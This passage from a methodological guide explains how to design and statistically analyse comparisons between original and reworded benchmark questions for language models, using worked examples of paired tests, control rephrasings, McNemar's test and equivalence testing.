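| Fewer words shared with the source text | Lower scores, especially for word-matching search | Scores fall less with a control rephrasing that keeps the shared words |
| Memorised questions | Lower scores on published questions, little change on new ones | The same kind of rewording lowers scores more on published questions than on new ones |
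| Changed clarity | Higher scores if the new wording is clearer, lower if it is vaguer | Scores change mainly on questions that people judge to be clearer or vaguer than before |
| Added information | Higher scores for most models | The original question does as well as the rewording once the model also receives the added information |
| Familiar phrasing | Higher or lower scores, depending on the model's training data | Models trained on the same content in different words do better on different versions |

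## Designing a comparison between original and rephrased question sets

The aim of the comparison is to estimate how much a given model's score changes when the wording of the questions changes and everything else stays the same. Many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a model has some probability of answering each question correctly in each wording. The effect of rephrasing is the average difference between these probabilities:

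effect = average over questions of [P(correct, rephrased) − P(correct, original)]

If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten in its original wording and six times in ten when it is rephrased, that question enters this average as −0.3. An average of −0.03 means that rephrasing lowers the score by three percentage points.

The average change in score can cover only the questions in the benchmark, or all the similar questions that its authors might have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes this distinction for ordinary scores and calls the two kinds benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark authors who only want to know how rephrasing changed their own scores can average over their own questions. If they conclude that rephrasing makes science questions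 harder in general, they also have to allow for the chance that it would affect other science questions differently.

The effect of rephrasing is the difference between a model's scores on the original and rephrased questions, but a study can easily report something else. PertEval (Li et al., 2024) concluded that four MMLU subjects overestimate GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge by 25.8 points. This is the model's score on the original questions, 81.3%, minus the share it got right in both the original and altered versions, 55.5%. But it scored 59.2% on the altered questions, so its score fell by only 22.1 points. The 25.8-point figure includes questions the model got right only in the original version, but doesn't subtract those it got right only in the altered version. A figure calculated this way can't be negative, and if a model's answers vary at random, it will be above zero even when the two versions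 are identical.

Most of the 22.1-point drop probably came from changes other than rewording. Li and colleagues also reversed the order of the options, relabelled them, put them before the question and told the model to judge each one separately. When they only reworded the questions, the score fell by 6.6 points.

### What must not change

To attribute a difference in scores to the wording of the questions, researchers have to keep the following the same for both sets:

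- the correct answers and, in multiple-choice questions, the options and their order
- the source text or, in a search benchmark, the whole collection of documents
- the instructions and any worked examples in the prompt
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs
- the grader, meaning the program, model or person that marks the answers
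- the version of the model.

Rewording the options can have a larger effect than rewording the questions. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, giving only the correct option its most favourable wording raised two larger models' accuracy on science questions by about 14 points, more than it raised the small model's. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points.

The grader can also create a score difference on its own. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, describes an error in marking multiple-choice answers. If a program takes the first capital letter in a reply as the model's choice, it reads "Answer: C" as option A. If the reworded questions prompt more such replies, the score falls even though the model chose the same options. Using the same grader for both sets doesn't prevent this, so it helps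 to read a sample of replies from each.

The model version is hard to control when a company runs the model on its own servers and may update it without notice. Researchers who test all the original questions in March and all the rephrased ones in May can't separate the effect of an update from the effect of the wording. They can avoid this problem by running both sets over the same few days, with the questions mixed in random order.

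### The same questions twice, or different questions

In a paired comparison, each model answers every question in both wordings, and it must do so in separate conversations so that it can't see its earlier answer. Separate conversations are enough for most language models, because they keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people can't start fresh in this way, since they never completely forget their previous thoughts.

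Pairing helps because hard questions tend to be hard in either wording, so their difficulty largely cancels when researchers subtract one result from the other. Wang gives figures for comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired analysis can detect a difference as small as about 11 points. A paired analysis can detect about 8 points, or 2 to 4 if each model answers every problem many times and researchers average the results. The gain from pairing two wordings may be larger or smaller, depending on how similarly a model does on them.

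A paired comparison works only if the two versions of each question match in everything but wording. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of models that control robots from written instructions, ran both wordings from the same starting positions in the same order. It also logged a hash (a short code computed from the data) of each starting position so that the researchers could check that the positions matched. Benchmark developers can likewise hash each question's source text, options and instructions to check that they match across versions.

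The rephrased set should also contain no original questions. In some runs of the robot study, a program picked at random from four wordings, one of which was the original. If rewording had lowered the success rate by eight points, these runs would have shown a loss of only about six. The log recorded each choice, so the original wordings could be removed afterwards. Navarro Carranza's program put the original question in the rephrased set whenever its automatic checks rejected every rewording. This kept the number of questions constant, but each such question pulls the measured effect towards zero, so it would have been better to leave those pairs out.

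Sometimes researchers can't fairly test the same person or model on both wordings of a question, because answering the first affects the answer to the second. A person who has just worked out an answer will recognise the question in new words. The same problem arises with an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks, or a model whose developer trains it on the submitted questions before the second test. If researchers can't clear the memory, they should randomly assign each question to one wording. With 1,000 questions, a model might answer 500 in the original wording and the other 500 in the new one.

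Random assignment makes the two groups equally difficult on average, which was not true of the high-overlap and low-overlap SQuAD questions. However, one group may still be somewhat easier in any one draw. If it contains ten more questions that the model can answer in any wording, the scores will differ by two points even if rephrasing has no effect. This design also can't identify flips.

Researchers can make up for part of this loss by splitting several people into two groups. One group answers questions 1 to 50 in the original wording and 51 to 100 in the new wording, and the other group does the reverse. Each person sees each question only once, but the researchers get answers to every question in both wordings.

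Asking everyone both versions in random order is not a good substitute, because the first version helps with the second. Random order cancels this advantage only if seeing the original helps with the rewording as much as seeing the rewording helps with the original.

### A third set that keeps the shared words

Original and rephrased sets give only the total effect of rephrasing, which combines the loss of shared words with everything else that the rewriter changed. To separate the two, researchers need a control rephrasing, which rewrites the question but keeps the words it shares with the source. For the invented sentence "The treaty was signed in Lisbon after eleven months of negotiation", the three versions could look like this:

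| Version | Question | Words shared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In which city was the treaty signed after eleven months of negotiation? | 10 of 12 |
| Control | After eleven months of negotiation, the treaty was signed in what city? | 10 of 12 |
| Low overlap | In what city did the parties conclude their agreement when nearly a year of talks ended? | 3 of 16 |

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in each version, with these results:

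| Set | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 80% |
| Control | 790 | 79% |
| Low overlap | 770 | 77% |

The total effect is the low-overlap score minus the original score, or −3 points. It splits into two parts:

- effect of rewriting = control − original = 79 − 80 = −1 point
- effect of lower overlap = low overlap − control = 77 − 79 = −2 points.

Without the control set, the researchers might have attributed all three points to the loss of shared words.

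The control set matters even more if rewriting makes questions easier. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o did little to lower the scores of most models they tested and sometimes raised them. They suggest that a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language, or that models may do better on text written by other models. Suppose the scores in the example had been 80% on the original set, 81.5% on the control and 79.5% on the low-overlap set. The total effect would be only −0.5 points, and the researchers might conclude that the model hardly relied on the shared words. But lower overlap would still have reduced the score by two points, with most of that loss hidden by the 1.5-point gain from rewriting.

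*Say It Another Way* comes close to a three-set design. It tested models on original questions, rewordings of specified types, and unrestricted rewordings. On MMLU, Gemma3-12B scored 56.7%, 55.5% and 54.3% respectively. However, the rewritten sets differ in how much freedom the rewriter had rather than in how much wording they share with a source text, since MMLU questions don't come with one. The scores therefore can't show how much accuracy the model lost because a question shared fewer words with its source.

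### Rewriting the question back again

A closer precedent for the control set comes from research on reward models, which score the replies of other models during training. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies how a reward model reacts to a single feature of a text. The obvious method of comparing scores before and after a language model changes that feature may not isolate its effect, because the rewriter may also change other things.

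They demonstrated this with film reviews by testing whether starting with a vowel affects a review's score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions have correct spelling, so comparing them correctly shows no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

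Benchmark authors could make a control set in the same way, by having a model rewrite each question to low overlap with the source and then rewrite the result to restore the source's words. The control would then contain most of the changes the rewriter tends to introduce, such as longer sentences. If the rewriter drops a detail in the first step and isn't given the original in the second, the detail is missing from both versions, so its loss counts as an effect of rewriting and not of lower overlap. The rewriter needs a list of the words to restore, but it should not get the whole passage, because it could use it to add clues. Reber and colleagues tested their method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, so its reliability for benchmark questions is unknown.

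### What the split assumes

The names of the two parts of the difference are accurate only if both rewritten sets preserve the questions' meaning equally well. Suppose the model missed 15 low-overlap questions and 5 control questions only because the rewriter had changed their meaning. Without those errors, the scores would have been 78.5% and 79.5%, so lower overlap would have lowered the score by one point instead of two. Human reviewers should therefore check both sets.

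Apart from the shared words, the control should also differ from the original as much as the low-overlap version does. This is difficult when a question consists almost entirely of shared words. In the treaty example, the control changes the word order and replaces only "which", while the low-overlap version replaces nearly everything. If "agreement" is harder to understand than "treaty", the added difficulty will look like an effect of lower overlap, even though it would also affect someone who had never seen the source. Longer questions leave more words for the control to replace. Researchers can at least use the same rewriter for both sets, allow it the same number of attempts, and compare the lengths of the rewritten questions.

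A control that keeps the shared words also stays closer to the original question, so a model that saw the original in training may recall the answer more easily from the control than from the low-overlap version. The difference in scores between the two would then partly reflect weaker recall of a memorised answer.

Finally, the split assumes that the effects add up. Clumsy phrasing might do no harm while the shared words still point to the right sentence, but a lot of harm once they are gone. Reber and colleagues need a similar assumption to prove that their method works, and must also assume that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions. A fourth set, in which the rewriter replaces only the shared words, can test whether the effects add up. Suppose the model in the example gets 785 of these questions right. Lower overlap alone then lowers the score by 1.5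 points, and other rewriting alone lowers it by 1 point. The remaining half point of the total loss occurs only when both changes are made together. A small team can skip this set, but should then describe the −2 points as the effect of lower overlap in questions that have already been rewritten.

### More rewordings, more rewriters and repeated runs

A single rewording of a question may be unusually clear or clumsy, so researchers can use several, average the model's results for each question, and then average over the questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* rewords six benchmarks five times each, which shows that this is feasible for more than 50,000 questions. The analysis must still count five versions of 1,000 questions as 1,000 questions, not 5,000.

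All of those rewordings came from GPT-4o mini, so they may share its habits and faults. Models can differ widely in how well they preserve a question's meaning. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark on analysing scientific data, uses a language model to make template-generated questions sound more natural. The paper compared 50 rewordings from each of three models with the original questions. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of cases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%, although Gemma is the largest of the three. Nearly all the rewordings were fluent, so checking only for fluency would have missed the difference.

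Using two rewriters helps only if every model answers questions from both. Navarro Carranza had Mistral-7B reword the questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen reword those for Mistral, so that neither model would benefit from its own style. On the easier science questions, Mistral lost 10 points and Qwen lost 6. Mistral may be more sensitive to wording, or Qwen may have written worse questions. Navarro Carranza acknowledges that the results reflect both models. Using rewriters that aren't being tested, and having every model answer all their questions, would avoid the problem. *RoParQ* (2025) uses two rewriters, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for every question. It also presents the options in eight orders and counts a question as fully correct only if the model is right in all eight. This is much stricter than an ordinary score, but averaging over the same eight orders for each wording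 would make the result less dependent on any one order.

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either wording, its results on the two versions will differ half the time even though the wording has no effect. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and acknowledge that they can't separate this random variation from sensitivity to wording. Running the original set at least twice gives a baseline. If 60 of 1,000 questions change from right to wrong or back between identical runs, 70 such changes after rewording are unremarkable.

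Setting the temperature to zero, as Navarro Carranza did, removes most of the variation between runs. But Wang notes that it can also change the average score, while averaging over several runs doesn't. If people normally use the model at a higher temperature, it is better to test it at that temperature and average several runs.

### People and newly written questions

A human baseline helps show whether the new questions are harder to understand. Li and colleagues had eight people rate how well their altered questions preserved the original knowledge, but did not test people on both versions. If people with the source text in front of them lose as many points as the models do, the models' loss is weak evidence that they depend on shared words more than people do. The comparison is imperfect because people also use matching words to find a sentence, so they should answer the control questions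 too. A lower score on those questions suggests that their wording is less clear.

Testing for memorisation requires newly written questions. Navarro Carranza suggests that memorisation may explain part of the loss, but tested only published questions. The new questions should come from similar sources, be written to the same instructions and go through the same rewriters. Researchers can then subtract the effect of rephrasing on the new questions from its effect on the published ones. The difference is the effect of any memory that the new wording disrupts. Running models on the control and low-overlap versions of the new questions also estimates the effect of lower overlap when models have no memory of the exact questions.

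### Fixing the analysis in advance

With two rewriters, three measures of overlap and five models, a team can calculate 30 results, and some will look impressive by chance. The team should decide beforehand which result is the main one, which questions to exclude and how many runs to do. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a step-by-step guide to planning AI evaluations, adapts pre-registration from medicine and psychology. Before collecting any data, the team uploads its plan to an archive that records the date. It can still change the plan or explore the results afterwards, but the final report has to explain the changes. Carro and colleagues designed the guide partly for small teams, and they allow the plan to stay private.

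### A protocol for a small team

This plan is for a benchmark whose questions come with a source text. It follows the order of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026), which starts with defining objectives, then covers running the tests, and ends with analysis and reporting. The numbers are examples, since the right sample size depends on the smallest effect that matters.

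1. **Choose the main result.** This could be the total effect of rephrasing for each model, with the effect of lower overlap as a secondary result.
2. **Select the questions.** Draw 500 published questions at random and write 200 new ones from similar sources.
3. **Reword them.** Have two language models that are not under test each write a control and a low-overlap version of every question. This gives five versions, including the original. Measure the overlap of each with its source.
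4. **Check the meaning.** Have people review the same number of control and low-overlap questions before any model under test answers them. Correct faulty versions, or remove the question from all sets.
5. **Register the plan.** Upload it with the exclusion rules, the prompts, the grader and a hash of each question file.
6. **Run the models.** Each model answers every version three times, in new conversations and in random order over a few days. For 700 questions in five versions, this means 10,500 answers per model. Save the full replies, the settings and the model version.
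7. **Test people.** Choose 100 questions and one rewriter. Three groups of five people each answer all 100, about a third in each of the three versions, and each group gets a different third in each version.
8. **Report the results.** Give the total effect and both of its parts for every model and rewriter, separately for published and new questions. Include the flips, the variation between identical runs, the number of excluded questions and any changes to the plan.

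Rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite roughly 25,000 film reviews twice. The checks in step 4 and the human baseline will take most of a small team's time. A team that can't carry out the whole plan could drop the second rewriter before the control set, because only the control set can separate the effect of lower overlap from that of rewriting.

The team should publish a random half of the 500 older questions in all five versions, along with the source texts, the prompts and the models' replies. Other researchers can then check the rewordings and repeat the analysis. The team should keep the rewordings of the other half private, along with all versions of the new questions, so that it can test future models on them. A model that trains on even one version of a new question may also do better on the other versions. The hashes from step 5 let the team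 prove later that it hasn't changed the private files.

NIST also keeps test data private in an evaluation programme it launched in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the purpose is to prevent models from being exposed to the data in advance. A small team has less control if it tests models on a company's servers, because the company receives every question. The team should choose a service that doesn't train on customers' data and record the date it first submits each question. If it can't rule out a leak, it should write new questions for models trained after that date.

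## Calculating the effect and its uncertainty

In the three-set example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly in the original wording and 770 in the low-overlap version. The two totals give the size of the effect, but its uncertainty also depends on how many individual questions flip. Suppose the researchers match the answers question by question and get this table:

| | Low-overlap version right | Low-overlap version wrong | Total |
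|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

The model lost 80 questions and gained 50. The effect of rephrasing is the gains minus the losses, divided by the number of questions:

effect = (50 − 80) / 1,000 = −0.030, or −3.0 percentage points

### The interval around the difference

With another 1,000 similar questions, or a second run, the researchers would have got a somewhat different number. To estimate how different, they can give each question −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 if it didn't flip. These values average −0.03. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or 0.13 − 0.0009 = 0.1291. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true effect, is

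√(0.1291 / 1,000) = 0.0114, or 1.14 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −5.2 to −0.8 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95% of studies. So rephrasing probably lowered the score, but the true loss could be less than one point or more than five.

If the researchers had kept only the two totals, they would have had to treat the sets as unrelated and add the variances of the two scores:

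√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 1,000) = 0.0184, or 1.84 points

The interval is now −6.6 to +0.6, which includes zero, so the same answers no longer give clear evidence of an effect. The interval is wider because pairing would have cancelled the differences in difficulty between questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two wordings on one model. Readers can't do the paired calculation from the two percentages alone, so benchmark authors should publish all four numbers in the table.

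The two parts of the effect are harder to establish than the total. Suppose the model answers 790 questions correctly in the control set. In the low-overlap set, it gets 70 of those wrong but correctly answers 50 that it had missed. The estimated effect of lower overlap is −2.0 points, with an interval from −4.1 to +0.1. The researchers can be fairly confident that rephrasing as a whole lowered the score, but less confident that the loss of shared words did.

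### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 130 flips. If rephrasing made no difference on average, a flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test statistic measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

(80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 900 / 130 = 6.92

If rephrasing had no average effect, about 0.9% of studies would produce a value at least this large (p = 0.009), which is well below the usual 5% significance threshold.

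With few flips, the p-value can depend heavily on which version of the McNemar test is used. Suppose a model answers 30 questions in both wordings and has four flips, all losses. The ordinary test gives p = 0.046, just significant at the 0.05 level. The exact version calculates the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way, which is 0.125. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.063.

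Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true effect. At the 5% threshold, the exact test gave a false alarm about 2% of the time on average, so it is too cautious and misses real effects. The ordinary test's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test in any situation, and the ordinary test if small violations are acceptable.

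The simple interval also performs poorly in small samples. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Gülhan, 2016) lists several replacements. The Bonett-Price method adds one loss, one gain and two questions to the data before calculating the interval. For the 30 questions, the simple interval runs from −25.5 to −1.2 points, and the Bonett-Price interval runs from −26.9 to +1.9. For the 1,000 questions, the two intervals are nearly the same.

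A team that tests many models also has to correct for the number of tests. With ten models and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result can be as high as 40%. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of ten p-values by 10, the next smallest by 9, and so on. If the example's p-value of 0.009 were the smallest of ten, the corrected value would be about 0.09, which is no longer significant. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares models' answers to the same items under different prompts and applies the Holm correction to all 40 of its tests.

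### How many questions are enough?

Before writing any rephrased questions, researchers can estimate how many they need. They have to choose the smallest effect they want to detect and the power, which is the chance that the study will find an effect of that size. For a power of 80% and the usual 5% threshold, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (f − d²) / d²

where f is the share of questions that flip and d is the effect, both as fractions. These are the numbers of questions needed:

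| Effect to detect | 5% of questions flip | 13% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 430 | 1,130 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 970 | 2,540 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 10,200 | 15,700 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. The example, with 1,000 questions and 13% flips, has only about 75% power, so about one in four such studies would miss a true 3-point effect. An analysis that treats the two sets as unrelated would need about 2,940 questions in each set for 80% power.

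The share of flips is hard to guess in advance, but a pilot with 100 or 200 questions gives a rough figure. Miller's example, which compares two models and makes different assumptions, needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. He suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions.

### When the result isn't significant

Researchers often report a non-significant difference as "no effect". *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the phrase in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based it on a non-significant test. But a difference can also be non-significant because the study is too small to detect a real effect. With 90 questions (the size of the QO-BENCH pilot), if 13% of them flip, the 95% interval extends about 7.4 points to either side of the estimate, so a study of that size could easily miss a 5-point loss.

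Researchers can show that rephrasing has too small an effect to matter, but not that the effect is exactly zero. They first decide how large a change in score would matter, then usually run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a loss larger than this limit, and the other whether they rule out a gain larger than the limit. If both are significant at 5%, the two wordings are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the limits. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) offers a free online calculator for these tests.

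Here are four invented results, with limits of 2 points in either direction:

| Questions | Losses and gains | Effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 and 50 | −3.0 | −5.2 to −0.8 | −4.9 to −1.1 | A loss, possibly large enough to matter |
| 1,000 | 65 and 60 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 | −2.3 to +1.3 | Undecided |
| 4,000 | 260 and 240 | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.6 | −1.4 to +0.4 | No effect large enough to matter |
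| 10,000 | 700 and 600 | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | −1.6 to −0.4 | A loss, but too small to matter |

The second and third studies both found a half-point loss that was not statistically significant, but only the third supports the claim that rephrasing made no practical difference.

Equivalence tests need slightly more questions than ordinary tests. If 13% of questions flip and the true effect is zero, Lakens's formula gives about 2,780 questions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points.

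The limits depend on how people use the scores. If buyers treat two models as equally good when their scores are within 2 points, then 2 points is a reasonable limit. Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to state their limits prominently and justify them. Researchers should also set the limits before seeing the results, since anyone can find limits wide enough to contain an interval they already know.

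### Questions that share a source text

All the calculations so far assume that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks several questions come from the same passage. If a rewriter replaces a technical term in all five questions about a passage, and the model doesn't recognise the replacement, it may get all five wrong. Those five errors provide little more evidence than one would.

Miller's solution is to calculate clustered standard errors. Researchers subtract the average effect from each question's value (−1, 0 or +1), add up the results within each passage, and square each passage's total:

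standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over passages of (passage total)²)

If the effects within a passage are unrelated, the totals stay small because positive and negative values cancel, and the standard error is about the same as before. If the effects are positively correlated, the totals and the standard error grow. With m questions per passage, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the effects on two questions from the same passage.

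Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 200 passages with five questions each. With a correlation of 0.1 within passages, the interval widens from [−5.2, −0.8] to [−5.6, −0.4]. With a correlation of 0.3, it widens to [−6.3, +0.3], and the effect is no longer significant.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages in his illustration, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, a set of school reading tests. These figures are for ordinary scores. The increase will often be smaller for the effect of rephrasing, because subtracting one result from the other cancels the difficulty a passage has in both wordings. The subtraction does not remove any tendency of the rewording to affect a whole passage.

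Results for rewordings of the same question are also related, so counting five rewordings of 1,000 questions as 5,000 separate pairs could make the standard error up to 2.2 times too small. Researchers can instead average the results for each question. These averages can be fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies, but the paired standard error still does.

### Separating wording from chance

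A model's score can stay nearly the same between runs while many of its individual verdicts change, even when the wording is identical. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, the researchers ran the same prompt twice on items that contained a flaw. In one group of 18 items, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine in the first run and eight in the second, but its verdict changed on seven.

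Repeated runs make it possible to estimate how many flips come from chance. Let p be the probability that a model answers a question correctly in the original wording, and q the probability in the new wording. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the rephrased question with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Some algebra shows that

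flips between wordings − average flips between identical runs = average of (q − p)²

Suppose that 90 of the 1,000 questions flip between two runs of the original set and 110 between two runs of the low-overlap set, for an average of 100. Chance then explains about 100 of the 130 flips between wordings. The other 30 correspond to an average squared change of 0.03, and the square root of that is 0.17. So the new wording typically raised or lowered a question's probability of a correct answer by about 17 points, even though the average change was only −3. (With only two runs of each set, the figure of 30 is itself quite uncertain.)

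Chance flips go in both directions, so they don't bias the estimate of the effect. They widen its interval, but averaging several runs narrows it again. In the example, chance contributes 0.100 to the variance of 0.1291, and real differences in how rewording affects each question contribute the other 0.029. With three runs of each version, the variance is 0.029 + 0.100/3 = 0.062. The interval narrows to between −4.5 and −1.5, and detecting a 3-point effect takes 540 questions instead of 1,130. The model has to give 1,620 answers per version instead of 1,130, but the researchers have only about half as many rewordings to check, and checking takes the most work.

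The gain may often be this large for comparisons between wordings. When Wang compared pairs of models, variation between runs usually added more noise than the choice of questions did.

With the same variances, the protocol for a small team, which uses three runs of each version, could detect an effect of about 3 points on its 500 published questions and 5 points on its 200 new ones (counting one rewriter). The protocol estimates memorisation by subtracting one effect from the other, so the estimate has the uncertainty of both, and the smallest difference it could detect is about 6 points.

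Setting the temperature to zero instead of averaging repeated runs can increase the variance between questions. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

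The intervals so far apply to similar questions in general. If benchmark authors care only about their own 1,000 questions, only variation between runs matters, and the interval for a single run of each version is −5.0 to −1.0. Wang criticises benchmark authors who measure uncertainty only by the spread of a model's scores across reruns on the same questions.

### Brittlebench's split of variance

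Romanou and colleagues measure sensitivity to wording in a different way. In Brittlebench, they record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one, and divide the variance of all these results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions' averages + average variance within questions

The first part reflects differences in difficulty between questions, so it is large if the model gets some questions right in every wording and others wrong in every wording. The second part is large if results change with the wording, and Romanou and colleagues call its share of the total the brittleness score.

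In the example, the model gets 1,570 of 2,000 answers right, or 78.5%, so the total variance is 0.785 × 0.215 = 0.169. A question that flips between wordings has one 1 and one 0, so its variance is 0.25, while a question with the same result in both wordings has zero variance. Since 13% of the questions flip, the wording part of the variance is 0.13 × 0.25 = 0.0325, and the brittleness score is 0.0325 / 0.169, or 19%.

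Romanou and colleagues treat the wording part as an upper bound because they ran each version only once, so it also includes any variation between runs. They assume this variation is small because they used nearly deterministic settings, but they can't check this from their data, particularly for models that run on a company's servers.

In the example's repeated runs, the average squared change in probability was 0.03. The variance of two values is a quarter of their squared difference, so the true wording part is 0.0075. Wording makes up 4% of the total variance, variation between runs 30%, and difficulty 66%. With a single run, more than three quarters of the apparent wording part was chance.

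The brittleness score has two other limitations. It doesn't show whether rewording lowers scores, because it would also be 19% if the model had 65 losses and 65 gains and the same 78.5% average over both versions. It also depends on the total variance, which is small when a model gets nearly everything right. A model with an average of 95% and 5% flips has a brittleness score of 26%, higher than the model in the example, although its answers change less than half as often. It is therefore best to report the numbers of losses and gains along with the score.

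### Does rewording affect some models more than others?

Rephrasing can change a ranking only if it affects models differently. A common mistake is to test each model separately and compare which results are significant. Suppose one model loses 3.0 points, with an interval from −5.2 to −0.8, and another loses 1.5 points, with an interval from −3.7 to +0.7. The first loss is significant and the second isn't, but the first model's change minus the second's is only −1.5 points. If the two models' flips are unrelated, the interval for that difference is about −4.7 to +1.7, so there is no good evidence that the first model is more sensitive to rephrasing. Tomek and colleagues cite a 2006 article about this mistake by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern.

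The correct test uses the difference between the two effects on each question:

D = (A rephrased − A original) − (B rephrased − B original)

If model A goes from right to wrong on a question that B gets right both times, D is −1. If A goes from right to wrong and B goes from wrong to right, D is −2. The average of D is the difference between the two effects. The paired formula gives its standard error, with clustering if the questions share source texts.

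In the hypothetical benchmark where two models swapped ranks, A fell from 800 to 740 correct answers and B from 780 to 760. Suppose A had 100 losses and 40 gains, and B had 70 losses and 50 gains. A's score fell 4 points more than B's. If the two models' flips are unrelated, the standard error of this difference is 1.6 points, and the interval for A's change minus B's runs from −7.1 to −0.9 points. This is fairly good evidence that rephrasing hurt A more. If the models tend to lose the same questions, the interval is narrower.

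The evidence for either ranking is weaker. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions in each version, the interval for A's 2-point lead on the original set runs from −0.4 to +4.4 points. B's 2-point lead on the rephrased set is just as uncertain. The researchers could therefore say with some confidence that rewording affected the models differently, but not which model is better on either version.

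Comparisons between strong and weak models also depend on whether the effect is measured in points or in errors. A fall from 50% to 45% is larger in points than a fall from 95% to 92%, but it increases errors by only 10%, compared with 60%. A model that scores no better than guessing can hardly score any lower. When models' original scores are far apart, researchers should therefore report the change in errors as well as the change in points.

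### When rank correlation is informative

For a larger group of models, researchers often summarise changes in ranking with a rank correlation. Kendall's tau compares every pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 if the ranking doesn't change and −1 if it reverses completely. Kostić and colleagues compared 23 models, which form 253 pairs. On MMLU, synonym substitution lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points, but tau was 0.98, so only two or three pairs changed places. A high tau therefore doesn't mean that rewording had little effect on scores. Tau was high here partly because the chosen models' original scores ranged from 13% to 86%, so most pairs were much too far apart to change places.

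Kostić and colleagues also calculated a lower bound for tau and called two rankings strictly equivalent only if tau was significantly above 0.9. Like an equivalence test, this requires positive evidence of stability. On SQuAD, synonym substitution gave a tau of 0.93, but the lower bound was 0.83, so the rankings did not qualify.

Rank correlation is a coarse measure when there are few models. For six open models, Romanou and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is based on how many places each model moves. If two neighbours in a ranking of six swap places, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.94, whether their scores differ by five points or a tenth of a point. Two equally good models will swap places about half the time by chance, so researchers should first calculate the rank correlation between two runs of the original set. If that is also 0.94, a value of 0.94 between wordings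 is no evidence that rewording changed the ranking. For two or three models with similar scores, the intervals for the differences between their scores are more informative than any rank correlation.

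## Results from comparisons on general knowledge, reading and reasoning tests

Models usually score lower when researchers reword well-known tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, but the size of the drop varies widely. It is less than one percentage point in some studies and as much as 10 in others, while one study reports an average gap of 75 points between models' best and worst cases. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers changed and how they measured the effect, rather than from the models.

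### How far did 34 models fall?

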